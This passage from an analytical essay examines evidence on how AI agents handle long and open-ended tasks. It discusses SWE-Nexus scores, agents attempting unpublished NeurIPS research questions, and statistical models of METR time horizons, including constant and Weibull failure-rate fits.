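Software tasks show a much steeper decline. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) composes programming tasks automatically and sorts them by scope. Across 12 models working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of tasks fully solved fell from 55.2% for easy tasks to 20.4% for medium and 7.4% for hard ones. Allowing four attempts at each hard task raised the share solved only to 10.2%. If every model had a 7.4% chance of solving every hard task on each attempt, four attempts would have raised it to about 26%.

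Random slips therefore can't explain most of these failures. The models solved a few hard tasks fairly often and the rest almost never. Some of this pattern reflects differences between the 12 models, but many tasks must have included a step that a given model could not do, or steps it could not combine, however often it tried. The scores don't show which, because they don't include the model's success on each step.

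### Research that agents could build but not direct

The clearest sign of a remaining gap comes from open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in a model's data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and GPUs for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

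The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the agent software, but the agents did all the engineering the research required. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Many of the failures were in deciding what to do next. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither changed direction fundamentally after the first ten hours, and both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a shortage of resources doesn't explain the result.

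One of these failures comes close to testing a primitive. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, objected that negative results from six hand-designed measures could not show that no measure would work. The human reviewer made nearly the same objection. So a model could find the flaw when that was its only task, but the agent running the project responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. This looks like a failure to use an available result when choosing the next step. However, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected anything.

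The agents may also have lacked some of the primitives. The model may be unable to think of a better experiment, or to judge whether a finding is worth publishing, even when someone sets up the decision for it. The researchers disagreed about whether the cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or premature commitment. The evidence covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so a fault in the original software is less likely to be the cause.

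OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on its researchers' everyday use of agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The company says that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. But an intervention could correct a calculation, supply a missing fact or change the plan, and only the last clearly concerns composition. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the figure excludes tasks that failed or had an uncertain result.

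*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the 20 November 2026 update to tests of research-related abilities by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

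These results fit the pattern Kirgis and colleagues found, and they also suggest an explanation other than composition. RL depends on automatic checks, so models may have had much less training in judgment than in coding. In that case, judgment is a weak primitive, and better composition would not fix it.

### Time horizons and a constant failure rate

METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, also concerns long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it and defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Researchers fit a curve to an agent's success rate at different task lengths, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. They calculate the 80% horizon in the same way.

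Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple explanation for these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human work that a task contains. If *h* is its 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

so *h* is the agent's half-life. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps, and the horizon formula puts the 80% horizon at ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole.

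Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. On METR's original tasks, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate and a half-life of 289 minutes, it should have succeeded at about 94% of 27-minute tasks, not 80%. Compared with any single constant rate, the model did too badly on short tasks or too well on long ones. If long tasks added a failure of composition on top of steady errors, success should have fallen faster with length, and the ratio should have been above the 0.32 that a constant rate predicts.

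One interpretation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*,

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where *s* sets the time scale and *k* determines how the failure rate changes. It stays constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimate was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate. He had expected an unusually low *k* for Opus 4.5 because of the wide gap between its horizons, and was puzzled when its estimate turned out much like the others.

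But differences among tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose that at every task length, an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its failure rate is constant throughout each task. Its 80% horizon is about 28 minutes, because at that length it fails nearly half of the harder tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 317 minutes, because at that length it still solves most of the easier tasks. The ratio of the two horizons is 0.09, the same as for Opus 4.5. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

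METR's data show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for a given model. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when a model attempted the same task several times, 83% of the sets of attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. If success rates barely change over this range, a small error in measuring them can move the 80% horizon by many minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, is near the top of the range.

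The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, its estimates of the 50% horizon rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5, and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

Zhao proves that curves like METR's cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls within a task. A curve with a ratio of one quarter or less is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise as each task goes on, if the tasks differ enough. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If an agent fails at a constant rate *r* on a task of length *t*, it succeeds with probability e^(−rt). It succeeds twice in a row with probability e^(−2rt), which is also its chance of completing a single task twice as long at the same failure rate. So if failure rates are constant within tasks, two successes at 30 minutes should be as common as one success at 60, averaged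 over many tasks. If failure rates rise within tasks, two successes at 30 minutes should be as common as one success at a length shorter than 60, such as 42 minutes.

Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records and found no sign that failure rates fall within tasks. For the five strongest models in the original data, the results suggested that the rates rise on average, as they would if mistakes compound or composition gets harder with length. Results from the newer data were less consistent. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed doing, none of the ten strongest models clearly showed this rise. The method assumes that attempts are independent and that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

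Even a confirmed rise could have two explanations. An agent might fail more often as it works through a task, or tasks that take people longer might contain harder steps. Zhao's single-author preprint depends on too many assumptions to show which is correct, and Zhao doesn't claim that it does. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on opening portions of the same task, each a different length. Adding success rates for the separate steps would bring this close to the comparison that premise 3 requires.

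Benchmark horizons may also overstate what agents can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents handle much shorter tasks inside these companies than METR's trend would predict. Real work often lacks clear instructions and automatic checks, so an agent has to decide more for itself. It also includes kinds of steps that benchmarks omit. Either difference could shorten the horizon.
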